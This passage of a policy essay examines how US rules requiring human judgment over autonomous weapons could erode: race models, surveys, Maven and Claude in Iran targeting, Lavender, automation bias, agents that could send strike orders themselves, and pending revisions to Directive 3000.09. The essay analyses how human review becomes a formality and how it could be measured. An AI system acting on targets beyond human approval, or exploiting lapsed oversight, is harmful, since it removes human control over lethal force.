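For a weapons rule, capability would be how well a force's AI plans and fights, and safety would be the human review and testing that slow it down. Suppose one power's AI takes two hours to turn intelligence into a strike, its rival's takes six, and human review adds three. The leader can review every strike and still act an hour before a rival that reviews nothing. If the rival cuts its time to four hours, the same review puts the leader an hour behind. Officials could therefore abandon a rule they had defended a year earlier, even if their values hadn't changed.

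The outcome is less clear when a power doesn't know how large its lead is. In the model, ignorance makes the race safer. With two teams, maximum enmity and μ = 1, the chance of disaster is 50% if nobody knows any team's capability, including their own, compared with 67% if everybody knows everything. But the model's teams weigh probabilities, unlike defence planners, whose job is to prepare for the worst plausible case. A planner who hears that the lead is between 0.1 and 0.4 will tend to act as if it were 0.1, and so will keep only a quarter of the safety that a lead of 0.4 would allow.

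A laboratory experiment gives the planner's version some support. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), paired participants repeatedly chose between safe and unsafe development without knowing when the race would end. The unsafe choice immediately brought faster progress and more money, but built up a private risk that could reach 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. Early habits, the opponent's behaviour and the fear of falling behind all pushed people towards unsafe choices, and their attitudes to risk did not fully explain their decisions. The participants had no military forces at stake, so the experiment provides evidence about the mechanism but does not show how strong it would be in a defence ministry.

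Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge some of the model's simplifications. Every team is equally hostile to every other, capabilities are either known exactly or not at all, and the race jumps straight to its end state. The model also leaves out how long a race lasts. *To regulate or not* (2019) describes a later model in which development takes many rounds and being safe lowers a team's payoff directly as well as slowing it down. That model treats short races separately from long ones.

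The model has two bigger problems when applied to weapons. Military competition has no point at which one side wins everything, so a power that falls behind can often catch up. The model also treats safety purely as a burden, but a reviewer who notices that the "missile" on the screen is a friendly jet makes the force stronger, and a power doesn't need a lead to benefit from that. The model applies best to review that takes time and rarely changes a decision.

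### A leader in a hurry

A lead allows a power to be careful without forcing it to be. On 9 January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the US defence secretary, signed an AI strategy in which the Department of War (2026) described military AI as a race and told its staff that "speed wins". Three days later, in a speech at SpaceX's base in Texas, he said that the risks to national security of "moving too slowly outweigh the impacts of imperfect alignment" (Department of War, *Remarks by Secretary of War Pete Hegseth at SpaceX*). Alignment here means how well an AI system pursues the goals its makers and users intend.

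Hegseth was talking about how quickly the department adopts AI, not about who approves a shot. The strategy doesn't mention Directive 3000.09, but it lists "test and evaluation" policies among the "blockers" to be eliminated where they slow fielding, and testing is the directive's firmest requirement. The strategy also creates a board that can waive non-statutory requirements, and it orders officials to align existing AI guidance with the strategy. The directive isn't a statute, although its own text gives the deputy secretary the power to waive senior review.

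The strategy also states that the United States leads its adversaries in military AI. In the model, a leader can take more care than a power in a close race, but Hegseth wants to extend the lead and treats care as an obstacle to doing so. He might answer that the lead would disappear if the department slowed down. In the Texas speech he also said that potential adversaries were running a "wartime arms race" while the United States had been running a peacetime science fair, which suggests a less comfortable lead. Either way, officials who believe they are ahead evidently don't feel obliged to use their lead to be more cautious.

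Some of the Pentagon's non-binding safeguards are already weak. In October 2026 the Government Accountability Office, which audits the executive branch for Congress, published a survey of officials on ten military AI projects. Four said their project's requirements were not aligned with the Pentagon's responsible-AI tenets, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*. The division that helps teach those tenets had filled three of its ten authorised posts. The tenets come from a 2021 memo and, unlike the directive, are not binding. The findings don't link the shortfall to fear of China or Russia.

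### Does a rival's weapon change people's minds?

A rival's choices seem to affect American public support for autonomous weapons. Gallup surveyed 3,128 adults in April and May 2025, and 39% supported developing AI-enabled autonomous weapons while 48% opposed it. If other countries developed them first, support rose to 53% and opposition fell to 32%, according to Vigers and Lall in *American Views on AI, National Security in 5 Charts*. Axios' *Many oppose AI weapons — until China builds them* (2025) reported that strong support roughly doubled to 25%. Gallup doesn't describe any random assignment, so part of the 14-point rise in support may come from the wording or order of the questions.

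*AI on the Battlefield* reports a similar result from an experiment with 2,500 American respondents, whose support for lethal autonomous weapons increased when they learned that rivals or allies were already developing them. Fear alone doesn't easily explain the effect of allies; perhaps people also find a weapon more acceptable once respectable countries have it. Competition from other countries made no difference to support for global limits on battlefield AI. The two results are consistent, because in both versions of the game a player may want to match a rival and still prefer that neither side had dropped approval.

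Michael Horowitz, who oversaw the 2023 reissue of the directive, ran a survey experiment on public attitudes to autonomous weapons in 2016. Among respondents given no context, 48% opposed the weapons, 38% supported them and 15% were unsure. Support rose when the weapons would protect American troops or work better than the alternatives. Horowitz says in The Colgate Maroon-News' *Public Attitude Toward Autonomous Weapons Systems* that moral qualms "go away" when people hear that adversaries already have the technology, but the article gives no figures.

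Charli Carpenter, a political scientist whose own 2013 survey had found majority opposition, objected in Duck of Minerva's *How Not to Measure the Public Conscience* (2016) that Horowitz had led his respondents. His scenarios described possible benefits of the weapons but never had the machines malfunctioning or slaughtering civilians. Horowitz (2016) replied in *Building social science knowledge on public attitudes and autonomous weapons* that he had wanted to see whether known opposition would survive favourable framing, because politicians frame issues too. Carpenter's method is better for finding out what people think before anyone tries to persuade them, but Horowitz's is more useful for predicting whether a government could win public support for changing its rule. Opponents of the change would also frame the issue, and they could cite targeting risks. Peace Research Center Prague's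 *Does the public support the usage of autonomous weapons* reports an experiment in the United States, Brazil, Germany and China in which information about those risks affected support similarly in each country. Whether the enemy was a terrorist group or an aggressive state had no significant effect.

Many people also remain morally uneasy about autonomous weapons. Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch (2026), in *Beyond Killer Robots*, asked 9,000 people in nine countries, including China and the United States, about six military uses of AI. Fully autonomous lethal force had the least support in every country. Yet people who saw greater risks in AI in general were more favourable to its military use, perhaps because they thought it was strategically necessary. Rocco, in *Three Quarters of Americans Support Limits on AI Surveillance, Autonomous Weapons*, reports a poll by Americans for Responsible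 Innovation, an advocacy group, in which 75% wanted meaningful human judgment in decisions to use lethal force. Many people could give that answer and also be among Gallup's 53%, because they could want their country to build autonomous weapons if others have them and still want a person to decide when the weapons kill.

A rival's choices may sway officers less than the public. In October 2023 Paul Lushenko of the US Army War College surveyed nearly 100 senior officers at the army and navy war colleges. Each rated their trust in nine randomly generated descriptions of military AI. Trust fell sharply when the AI was both lethal and autonomous. A lack of oversight lowered trust even when officers learned that China or Russia was adopting such technology, according to Modern War Institute's *Trust but Verify*. Nearly 500 officer cadets, who will be the senior officers of the 2040s, were more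 trusting, and more willing to accept misidentified targets when the AI contributed most to the mission. In *AI, trust, and the war room*, Lushenko (2026) also found that human control and international oversight raised senior officers' trust in AI for strategic decisions.

These officers were a convenience sample, and Lushenko measured whether they expected the AI to perform reliably, not whether they would keep the rule. Lushenko (2023) warned in *US military officers can approve the use of AI-enhanced military technologies* that an officer can approve a weapon without trusting it. If the order comes from above and the enemy seems to be ahead, officers who distrust the weapon may do no more than ask for more testing.

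### When a rival's choice should count for less

A rival has its own reasons to keep people in charge, since autonomous weapons could hit its own troops, start a war its leaders didn't want, or obey whoever hacked them. In the first version of the game, suppose fear of losing control lowers the value of dropping approval by 1 point, whatever the other side does. The rival will then keep approval if it sees more than a one-in-three chance that the other side will show restraint, down from two in three. That should also make it easier for the other side to expect restraint from the rival. The Chinese Communist Party, for example, has insisted since Mao that the party must command the gun, and machines that choose their own targets don't fit easily with that principle.

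But a ruler who fears a coup may trust machines more than officers, who might refuse an order out of conscience. And a cheap drone that flies away from its own lines threatens neither the regime nor many of its soldiers. Fear of losing control is therefore a better reason to expect human review of large decisions, such as opening an offensive, than of attacks by small drones.

Reports that a rival has already dropped approval also deserve suspicion, as the disputed Kargu-2 case in Libya showed. Suppose that A puts the chance that B has dropped approval at 20%, and then reads that B has used a fully autonomous drone. If such a report would appear 90% of the time when B has dropped approval, and 50% of the time when it hasn't, the chance rises only to 31%, just under the one in three at which A should follow. A second, independent report would raise it to 45%, but two newspaper reports about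 the same wreck are not independent. The evidence from Ukraine is better, but it concerns small drones in one war, so an American planner can learn little from it about how a Chinese headquarters approves its targets.

Even a proven case doesn't settle what A should do, because the payoffs depend on the situation. The first table gives A 0 for being the only side to keep approval. That may be about right for a ship that faces sixty drones, but it is too low for a headquarters that has hours to check its target list. If keeping approval alone were worth 2.5 there, more than the 2 from matching B, A should keep it whatever B does.

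## How a rule can loosen while its text stays the same

A government that wants fewer human checks on its weapons may never need to publish a new rule. Officials can read the existing rule more loosely, hand important choices to software it doesn't cover, or let human approval become routine. They may not notice that they are changing anything.

### What counts as "appropriate"

Directive 3000.09 deliberately lets the "appropriate" level of human judgment depend on the circumstances. According to Just Security, these include how the weapon might fail and how much time there is to engage.

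Better AI changes some of these factors. Suppose an air force makes operators confirm every vehicle because its recognition software misidentifies one in 20, while a trained operator misidentifies one in 50. A few years later, the software misidentifies one in 500. When the operator and the software disagree, the operator is now usually wrong. An official could conclude in good faith that confirmation is no longer appropriate, without any change to the directive's central sentence.

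The official's reasoning works only if judgment means recognising vehicles. An operator may also see that a crew is trying to surrender, or that the convoy has stopped beside a clinic. An official who counts noticing such things as part of judgment would want much more evidence before dropping the confirmation, and the directive doesn't settle which meaning of judgment applies.

The text also doesn't specify a minimum level of human judgment. A weapon that no person had decided to use could not plausibly meet the standard. But a commander who decides once to release a hundred drones over a district has exercised some judgment, and the text leaves open whether that is enough.

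### The tanks that scattered

The definition of a "specific target group" is tighter, but officials can stretch it too. In a case described in Just Security, a brigade launches drones 20 minutes after aerial reconnaissance detected a tank formation, and the tanks scatter to find cover before the drones arrive. The commander's order met the definition at launch, but it is unclear whether it still covers each tank after they split up.

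On a strict reading, the commander selected a formation that no longer exists, so the drones must break off or ask for instructions. On a looser reading, the commander selected those ten tanks, wherever they are now. That reading is reasonable if a sensor has followed each one since the sighting, because the drones are then only carrying out the commander's choice. On the loosest reading, any tank the drones find nearby presumably came from the formation.

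The loosest reading gets weaker with every minute after the sighting. A tank driving across country at 30 km/h covers 10 kilometres in 20 minutes, so even before adding the drones' flight time, the ten tanks could be anywhere in a circle of about 314 square kilometres. If ten other enemy tanks are in the same circle and the drones find both groups equally easily, half of the tanks they attack will be ones nobody selected. A surveillance drone that tracked each original tank to within a kilometre would cut the search area to at most 31 square kilometres.

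The loosest reading in effect turns the order into "destroy the tanks you find here", which names a general class of target, and the directive's glossary excludes such classes. But a commander may see little harm in it, since enemy tanks are lawful targets whichever formation they belong to. The danger grows if units get used to this reading and then apply it to a column of pickup trucks, which civilians also drive. Just Security adds that if the swarm then broke the law of war, it is unclear whether the commander who approved the original attack would be responsible.

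The Pentagon could close this gap by adding one sentence, for example "A selection lapses when the force loses track of the target." Otherwise, the rule's meaning will depend on what units do and what their lawyers accept.

### The April 2026 targeting doctrine

In April 2026 the Pentagon approved a new version of its doctrine on joint targeting, which sets out how the US armed forces decide what to attack. The document is unclassified but hasn't been released, and the latest public version dates from 2018. Bloomberg News reviewed the new text for a report that NDTV carried. A new chapter on the future of targeting describes a shift from current systems, in which a human initiates actions, to ones in which "AI initiates actions with human monitoring". It also warns that the speed of war and adversaries' advances in AI "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems".

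The Pentagon responded that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions, and that its AI does not autonomously select or strike targets. This statement is about the present, so it is compatible with the chapter, which is about the future. But the Pentagon didn't define "critical", so officials could stop requiring a human in the loop for a decision once they no longer regarded it as critical. The claim about targets also holds only if "AI" excludes older automation, such as the Phalanx gun's automatic mode.

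The doctrine can't override the directive, which already allows weapons that people only monitor. The doctrine will probably have a slower effect. Staff officers train on it, and an official deciding in 2029 whether monitoring is an "appropriate" level of judgment could cite a chapter that treats monitoring as the expected next step.

An official who wanted to keep closer control could cite the same document. It tells the armed forces to avoid over-relying on AI output without human oversight, makes commanders responsible for following the law of war and expands the guidance on reducing civilian harm. It also says AI-assisted decisions need unambiguous ethical guidelines, but doesn't supply them. The Joint Staff says the revision took several years, so the new chapter shouldn't be read as a lesson from the Iran war, which had begun only weeks earlier.

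### Choosing targets before any weapon is involved

The directive covers weapons, but much of target selection now happens in decision-support systems. The best-known American one is the Maven Smart System, made by the software company Palantir. It grew out of Project Maven, which the Pentagon launched in 2017 to help analysts search drone footage. Newsmax's *AI at War* (2026) describes a demonstration in which an official showed the system turning an observed threat into a set of options for a commander. Military Times' *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (2026) reports that the system also classifies targets, recommends weapons and assembles strike packages, while Anthropic's Claude model ranks targets by importance and drafts a legal justification for each strike.

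All of this happens before launch. If an officer then approves the package and a missile flies to the coordinates, the missile is an ordinary guided weapon and a person has ordered the strike. The strike would comply with the directive's rules on autonomy even if the officer had added nothing to the software's proposal.

*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) reports that before 2026 a US Army corps with Maven and 20 people performed about as well as a targeting cell in the 2003 Iraq war that had needed more than 2,000. Most of the 2,000 probably spent their time moving and matching data, but any of them might also have noticed a mistake.

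#### Iran

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. US Central Command has confirmed that it used AI tools to screen incoming data, which freed human analysts for verification and higher-level analysis. It didn't name the tools, but they included Maven and Claude, according to people familiar with the operations cited in *US military relying on AI as tool to speed Iran operations* (Manson, 2026). American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. The total reached 13,000 within a month, according to *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026).

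The Pentagon and Palantir wouldn't tell Newsmax how well Maven had performed, but Shyam Sankar, Palantir's chief technology officer, gave some figures in a television interview quoted in Democracy Now!'s *The AI War on Iran* (2026). He said that planning about a thousand strikes for the 2003 war had taken 50 to 100 people six months, while one person had now done the equivalent work for twice as many targets in two weeks. Sankar's company sells the software, but if his figures are right, the labor per target fell more than a thousandfold.

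The strike totals don't show how long anyone spent checking a target. Planners may have prepared many of the first day's targets months or years earlier. Former officials told O'Connor that the software largely worked as programmed, but that the people behind it may have been unable to keep up. In September, witnesses warned Congress that human approval may not guarantee control (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*).

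On the first day of the war, a Tomahawk missile hit an elementary school in Minab and killed at least 168 people, according to UN and Iranian officials. The school was less than 100 yards from a Revolutionary Guard naval base and had once been inside the base's perimeter. People briefed on the preliminary findings told CNN that Central Command had used outdated intelligence to set the coordinates. Former military officials blamed humans, not AI, for the outdated data in Maven, Military Times reported in late March. A week later the Pentagon was still investigating whether Maven had played a role, according to Democracy Now! None of this evidence shows that AI chose the school.

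If the preliminary findings are right, the missile worked as it should have, but the database was wrong. The tests the directive requires would not have caught the error because they cover only weapons. Better software might have caught it, since the school had its own website. Several targeting experts told Bloomberg they hoped future systems would check targets against public sources such as Google Maps and flag anomalies for a person to review.

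#### Gaza

Israel's use of AI in Gaza is more disputed. In April 2024 the journalist Yuval Abraham, citing six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers, reported in *+972 Magazine* and *Local Call* that the army had relied heavily on AI-derived target lists and had cut back its checks. He reported approvals that took about 20 seconds, an error rate of about 10% and a list of 37,000 people. According to an article in The Cove, the Australian Army's professional discussion site, the Israeli military acknowledged that the system, Lavender, existed, but described it as a database for cross-referencing intelligence and called the figures baseless.

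Kahn and colleagues accept that Israel used Lavender and a second system, Gospel, to generate targeting recommendations. But they think the early reports that operators had only seconds to decide are probably incorrect. They believe Israel's use of Lavender reflected how much confidence its commanders required before a strike.

Even on that account, a commander could loosen control without changing any weapon. Suppose, with invented numbers, that software scores each person on how likely he is to be a fighter. At a strict threshold, it lists 1,000 people as fighters, and 5% of them, or 50, are not. At a looser threshold, it lists 5,000, and 20% of them, or 1,000, are not. Moving from one threshold to the other means editing a single number. The law of war would still apply to that change, but a directive on autonomous weapons would not.

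#### Agents

Software agents could widen the gap. Scale AI, a US technology company, uses the term "agentic warfare" for AI that plans, tests and carries out multi-step actions. Suppose such an agent finds a missile launcher, picks a drone already in the air and prepares the attack order. As long as an officer reviews and sends the order, the drone is semi-autonomous. If the agent sends the order itself, no person has selected the target, and the agent and drone together function as an autonomous weapon, as the directive defines it.

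A reviewer who examined the drone and the agent separately might not see an autonomous weapon, because the drone attacks only the targets it receives and the agent is a program on a server. To see one, officials would have to review the two together, as the broader definition proposed by Bondar and Mande would require.

The directive also exempts decision-support systems from its rule that an approved weapon must go through senior review again if its algorithms change substantially. Newsmax reported that in April 2026 the Pentagon was considering models from Google, OpenAI and xAI to replace Claude in Maven. A new model might rank targets very differently, but the directive would not require a review of the change. Some legal scholars discussed in The Cove have asked whether such a change should require a new legal review.

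### A drone that its settings hold back

Even for weapons the directive clearly covers, the restraint may be only a setting, as with Anduril's Altius drones. According to Just Security, the drones run on Lattice, the company's AI platform, which lets them recognise and track targets and coordinate group attacks under one operator.

To let weapons it already has attack without the operator's final approval, a military would edit a software permission, rewrite the operating procedure and retrain the operators. It wouldn't need a new airframe, sensor or factory. A software update could change a whole fleet in days, whereas developing a new weapon usually takes years, which gives lawyers, budget officials and Congress time to object.

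The directive forbids this without the required approval, but a force that loosened a setting during an attack could easily restore it the next morning.

Some limits on autonomous weapons exist because the technology isn't good enough yet. The weapons can still behave unexpectedly in unfamiliar surroundings, and an enemy might hack them. If more capable AI fixes these faults, engineers and officers who supported a limit only on technical grounds will have no reason left to defend it. Anyone who supports it for other reasons will need to have stated them before the faults are fixed.

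### When approval becomes a formality

A military can also keep the setting, the procedure and the officer who approves each target, but lose the officer's judgment to automation bias, the tendency to rely on an automated system more than its reliability justifies. The opposite error, algorithm aversion, is rejecting a system's advice when it should be followed.

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023; journal publication 2024) tested both on 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants had to tell friendly aircraft from enemy ones by the shape of the wings and tail. After five practice rounds with feedback, they judged ten more pictures of partly obscured aircraft, with only ten or seven seconds to answer. In most rounds, a teammate then offered an opinion, and the participant could keep or change the answer. The teammate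 was either an AI or a human analyst, and was either extensively tested or still in testing. The advice was randomly right or wrong.

People changed their answers 23% of the time. When the advice came from an AI, the estimated rate was 20% among people with the least knowledge and experience of AI, peaked at 25% among those with somewhat more, and fell to 16% among those with the most. A little familiarity with AI therefore seems to make people more willing to defer to it, while a lot makes them less willing. People also switched more often when the pictures were harder, and less often if they had done well in practice.

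Changing an answer wasn't necessarily a mistake, however, since much of the advice was right. Participants averaged only 2.65 correct answers out of five during practice, barely better than chance, so many had good reason to take advice. They were also members of the public, not soldiers.

In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues ran the same experiment on 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with the 702 civilians from the earlier survey who were closest to them in age and education. In the easier rounds, the cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 3.9% of trials, compared with 9.0% for the civilians. Those trials include ones in which the advice was right. When the advice was wrong, the estimated rates were 8.3% for the cadets and 18.2% for the civilians, after adjusting for differences between the groups.

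Both groups were much more likely to reject good advice, which they did in about 45% of trials. The researchers can't tell whether this was distrust of the AI or confidence in their own first answer. Either way, rejecting good advice is a risk in combat. When the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, the ship's Aegis system had correctly identified it as civilian, according to Kahn and colleagues, but the crew rejected the identification. Results like these also give a commander an argument for removing the human check, since a reviewer who overrules good advice makes the force less accurate.

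The cadets' results are encouraging, though they don't come from complete outsiders. Horowitz oversaw the directive's 2023 reissue, and Samotin works at West Point. The more serious limitation is that the survey took a median of 12 minutes, while an officer in a targeting cell might see correct recommendations for months before a wrong one appears. An earlier research review, which Kahn and colleagues cite, found that people made more automation-bias errors with a system that was always highly accurate than with one whose accuracy varied.

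As AI gets better, human approval may become a weaker check even as results improve. Suppose a headquarters reviews 500 targets a day and its software is wrong about 5% of them, or 25. Alert reviewers catch 80% of these mistakes, or 20, and five get through. Later the software is wrong about only 0.5%, or 2.5 a day on average, but the reviewers have stopped paying attention and catch just 20%. They now catch one mistake every two days, or one in every thousand targets they review, and two a day get through. The commander sees fewer wrongful strikes than before and has little reason to suspect that the review has failed.

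If the software then encounters something unfamiliar, such as enemy trucks disguised as buses, its errors could jump back to 25 a day. Reviewers who still caught only 20% of them would let 20 through each day.

People who supervise civilian AI agents already report the first signs of this. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, describe users who approve one request after another until they no longer pay close attention. Users may also lose the skills to judge the work because they no longer do it themselves. The paper draws on other people's studies, few of them military, so it can't show how quickly this would happen in a targeting cell. Its proposed remedies include deliberate pauses, training to recognise fatigue and rotating reviewers. The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran* likewise argues that analysts must know when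 to question a machine's recommendations.

### Who checks the software

The West Point cadets were nearly twice as likely to change their answers when they heard that the adviser had been extensively tested. That is sensible only if somebody has done the testing and keeps checking the system after the armed forces start using it. The October 2026 review by the Government Accountability Office (GAO) is relevant here, though it didn't examine compliance with Directive 3000.09.

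The ten projects in the GAO's survey were among more than 300 at the Pentagon. Four of the ten officials surveyed said their project's requirements did not match the responsible-AI tenets. Six said their teams had identified risks in using the project in an operational environment, and three didn't know whether anyone would continuously monitor the project after deployment, according to KJZZ.

The six may be good news, because a careful team should find risks. A majority also reported taking at least initial steps to set up oversight and apply the tenets, according to ExecutiveGov's *GAO Urges Pentagon to Fix Responsible AI Council, Staffing*, and some projects were still at an early stage. Not knowing about monitoring is more worrying, because a system that worked in testing can fail when the enemy or the surroundings change.

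Ten projects are too few to support an estimate for the whole department, and the GAO did not choose them at random. Even in a random sample, four out of ten would be consistent with a true share anywhere from about 12% to 74%.

As of April 2026, 29 of the 64 efforts in the Pentagon's responsible-AI plan were incomplete, according to Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (2026). The council that coordinates the work didn't meet between late 2024 and August 2025, though nobody repealed the responsible-AI tenets in that time. Officials blamed the gap on other priorities, including guidance on generative AI. Four parts of the department said they had run into problems during the gap that more collaboration could have eased.

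### Why a flexible standard might last longer

The standard may also have lasted because "appropriate" is vague. A ship's crew under missile attack could not have followed a rule that a person must approve every shot, so the Navy would have needed an exemption or ignored the rule. Soldiers who ignore a rule they consider impossible may also skip the tests and legal reviews that go with it. The flexible standard allows the crew to switch the ship's gun to automatic, but still requires the gun to pass its tests.

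A flexible standard can also tighten without new text. After an accident, officials could decide that the appropriate level of judgment for a certain drone had risen. They could then, the next day, start requiring an operator to confirm each target, without first having to agree on a new directive.

But the pressure to loosen the standard is more constant than the pressure to tighten it. Jamming, large salvos and fear of a rival push officials towards less human judgment every day of a war. Accidents push the other way, but they are occasional, and secrecy or a shortage of evidence can hide their causes. Each looser reading also becomes a precedent for the next. Flexibility therefore makes the standard's wording more likely to survive, but makes it less certain what that wording will require in ten years.

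Armed forces can reduce this risk by keeping the broad standard and adding some fixed requirements for how units apply it. The article in The Cove suggests that units require a second officer's approval for AI-recommended strikes above a set threshold, such as a certain probability of civilian harm. It also suggests that the legal officer check whether the target is lawful based on the evidence the unit holds independently of the AI. Both steps take time, but a headquarters can usually spare it.

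A headquarters could also measure whether its reviewers still exercise any judgment when they approve targets. It could slip known false targets into the queue, with a safeguard so that no weapon could act on them, and count how many the reviewers rejected. A team that rejected 45 out of 50 would be doing its job, but if it rejected only five, its review would be a formality regardless of what the directive required.

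## How a directive is formally rewritten, and who can prevent it

If offices and units read Directive 3000.09 loosely, outsiders may see no sign of it. A rewrite is easier to see, because it produces a signed document that the Pentagon must report to the defence committees of Congress within 30 days. But no outside body had to approve the 2012 or 2023 text, and none has to approve the version that President Trump ordered in June 2026.

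### From a contract term to a presidential order

The administration sought to change its AI contracts before it turned to the directive. In January 2026, it ordered that companies selling AI to the department accept "any lawful use" of their products. The department had already insisted in September 2025 that Anthropic make Claude available for "all lawful uses", according to the company's court petition, which The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label* summarises.

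The phrase removes every limit on use that isn't a law, and Directive 3000.09 is only a policy. Suppose a company accepts the phrase in a contract while the directive still requires senior review for a certain kind of drone, and the department later drops that review. The drone is as lawful as before, so the company has already agreed to let its model run on it. A company that had relied on the directive to keep its model out of unreviewed weapons would have no say.

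National Security Presidential Memorandum 11, the June order for an update within 90 days and yearly reviews after that, deals with the directive in one sentence. Under the White House text, the update must also be consistent with four policies that the memorandum sets for all national security agencies:

- adoption, which includes removing "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment";
- adaptation of commercial and open-source AI from many suppliers;
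- assurance that systems are reliable, robust, steerable and controllable, backed by rigorous testing;
- accountability of commanders and agency heads, mainly for protecting civil liberties.

An official could use the first policy to argue for abolishing senior review and the third to argue for keeping it. None of the four policies mentions human judgment over the use of force.

The nearest thing to it is "controllability", which the memorandum defines as the ability to monitor a system's operation and outcomes and take corrective action as needed. Nobody can monitor a drone in flight if it has no radio link. On a strict reading, the memorandum therefore restricts such a drone more than the 2023 directive does, which allows it after senior review. On a looser reading, engineers meet the definition if they study the results of one mission and correct the software before the next. The people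 drafting the new directive can choose either reading.

The yearly review may matter as much as the first update, since the department previously went ten years between versions. If each revision had a 10% chance of weakening an important safeguard (an invented figure), the risk over a decade would be 10% with one revision and about 65% with ten annual revisions. Officials would also have ten chances to tighten the rule after an accident, and in a quiet year they might change nothing.

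No revised text had become public by early December, three months after the 3 September deadline. The drafters may disagree, or they may have finished and not released the result; there is no public evidence either way. The memorandum also ordered a classified annex by the same date, so part of the policy could stay secret even after a new directive appears. Missing the deadline has no legal penalty. The memorandum creates no right enforceable in court, so an advocacy group couldn't use it to force publication or block a version it disliked.

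### Continuity or fewer safeguards?

*What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*, published by the Council on Foreign Relations, a US think tank, contains separate assessments by Nguyen and Horowitz. Horowitz sees "more continuity than change". He points out that experts in both parties have long wanted a human chain of command to be accountable for military AI, and that people already expected an update to the directive. He thinks a new version could simply be easier to understand, which would help because so many officers have misread the directive. But he adds that everything depends on the new version's substance.

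In *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), the privacy advocacy group EPIC dismisses the memorandum's references to constitutional rights and civil liberties as lip service. Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) describes a decisive shift in priority from cautious governance to fast adoption. Rocco's *White House National Security AI Memorandum Takes Meaningful Steps* reports that Americans for Responsible Innovation, which usually favours AI safeguards, welcomed the memorandum as a meaningful step.

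The memorandum rescinded President Biden's National Security Memorandum 25 of October 2024 and its accompanying guidance. Under Biden's framework, companies could volunteer their most advanced models for testing through a civilian standards institute. Vinh Nguyen, a former chief responsible AI officer at the National Security Agency, explains that the new approach moves testing inside the national security agencies and makes assurance a condition of the contract. The government can therefore require tests that used to be optional, but the agencies that want the product will also judge the results.

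Neither side can yet prove its case on weapons, because the memorandum leaves the weapons rules to the unpublished directive. The administration's other documents point towards looser rules. The January strategy treated testing policies that slow fielding as obstacles, and the April targeting doctrine anticipated AI that initiates actions while humans monitor it. Horowitz worries that not everyone will believe this White House when it promises accountability, even where the wording is good.

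### A command for autonomous warfare

On 30 September 2026, Hegseth announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command, which would bring the armed forces' scattered drone efforts together under a four-star officer. Owen West, who took leave from running the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit, leads Project Agincourt, the team designing the command. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reported on a 30 November memo that sets the timetable. The Pentagon plans to send Trump its choice of commander by 7 January 2027, and the command should begin initial operations by 1 October.

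Accounts differ on whether Congress could prevent the creation of the new combatant command. According to Vincent, it needs authorisation by statute. According to National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*, the president can create it under existing law if he notifies Congress within 60 days. The second account is more convincing because it identifies the law and a precedent, Trump's re-establishment of Space Command in 2019. Congress has more say over Hegseth's plan to give the command its own budget and purchasing authority, like those of US Special Operations Command, because this may require legislation.

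According to a memo from Project Agincourt's leaders, the secretary "can delegate available authorities as necessary" if Congress doesn't legislate. They may need this fallback, since support in the defence bill looked tenuous in early December, according to Defense Daily's *Pentagon Sets Milestones For Establishing AUTOWARCOM, As NDAA Support Looks Tenuous*.

The command would create pressure to change the directive, because its commander's success would depend on getting large numbers of uncrewed systems into service. The officials who conduct senior reviews have broader jobs that don't depend on this. The Army alone wants to speed up the fielding of autonomous artillery and missile systems, combat vehicles and reconnaissance systems by fiscal year 2028, which begins on the day the command is supposed to start work. Any of these that select their own targets would need two reviews unless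 an exemption applied. The review process has apparently handled few weapons, if any, so it could suddenly have a backlog, and the new commander would be well placed to complain about it. But a single command could also collect test results and accident reports that separate services now hold, which would help reviewers who wanted to be strict.

### What Congress can stop

In June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee put rules on autonomous weapons into its draft of the National Defense Authorization Act, the yearly law that sets defence policy. The text largely follows a bill by two Democratic senators, Chris Coons and Jack Reed, and the committee's Republican majority accepted it. The committee also urges the department to "maximize uses" of these weapons, according to Liang.

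The draft keeps the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" and requires that operators be able to supervise a system and to intervene or end its operation. The system must also have fail-safe mechanisms for manual control, provide enough monitoring data to the people controlling it, and keep records of the data and logic it used to select targets.

Read literally, these requirements go further than Directive 3000.09. A drone that searches for trucks a hundred miles away without a radio link can't be supervised or returned to manual control. It might meet the requirement for a way to terminate the operation, if a timer that ends the search counts, but it is harder to see how it would meet the others. Records are a similar problem, because a drone that can't transmit its records destroys them when it explodes. Unless Congress said more clearly what it meant, the Pentagon's lawyers would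 decide.

The draft would also ban AI from deciding to launch nuclear weapons, write senior review into law, and create a repository for failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. The Pentagon's operational test office would have to check that systems work in realistic conditions against adversaries who adapt. However, Liang reports that this year's Pentagon budget request would cut that office's funding by two-thirds. Even if Congress requires the tests, the office would probably do fewer of them or do them less thoroughly.

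The House version covers less. Its main AI provisions are a programme for reporting incidents and vulnerabilities and a framework for deploying AI models faster, according to MeriTalk's *House Armed Services Committee Advances $1.15T Defense Bill After Marathon Markup*. Both versions would collect reports of failures, so incident reporting is the provision most likely to survive negotiations. It would give later reviewers evidence, but it wouldn't stop the department from changing the directive.

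#### A bill stuck for other reasons

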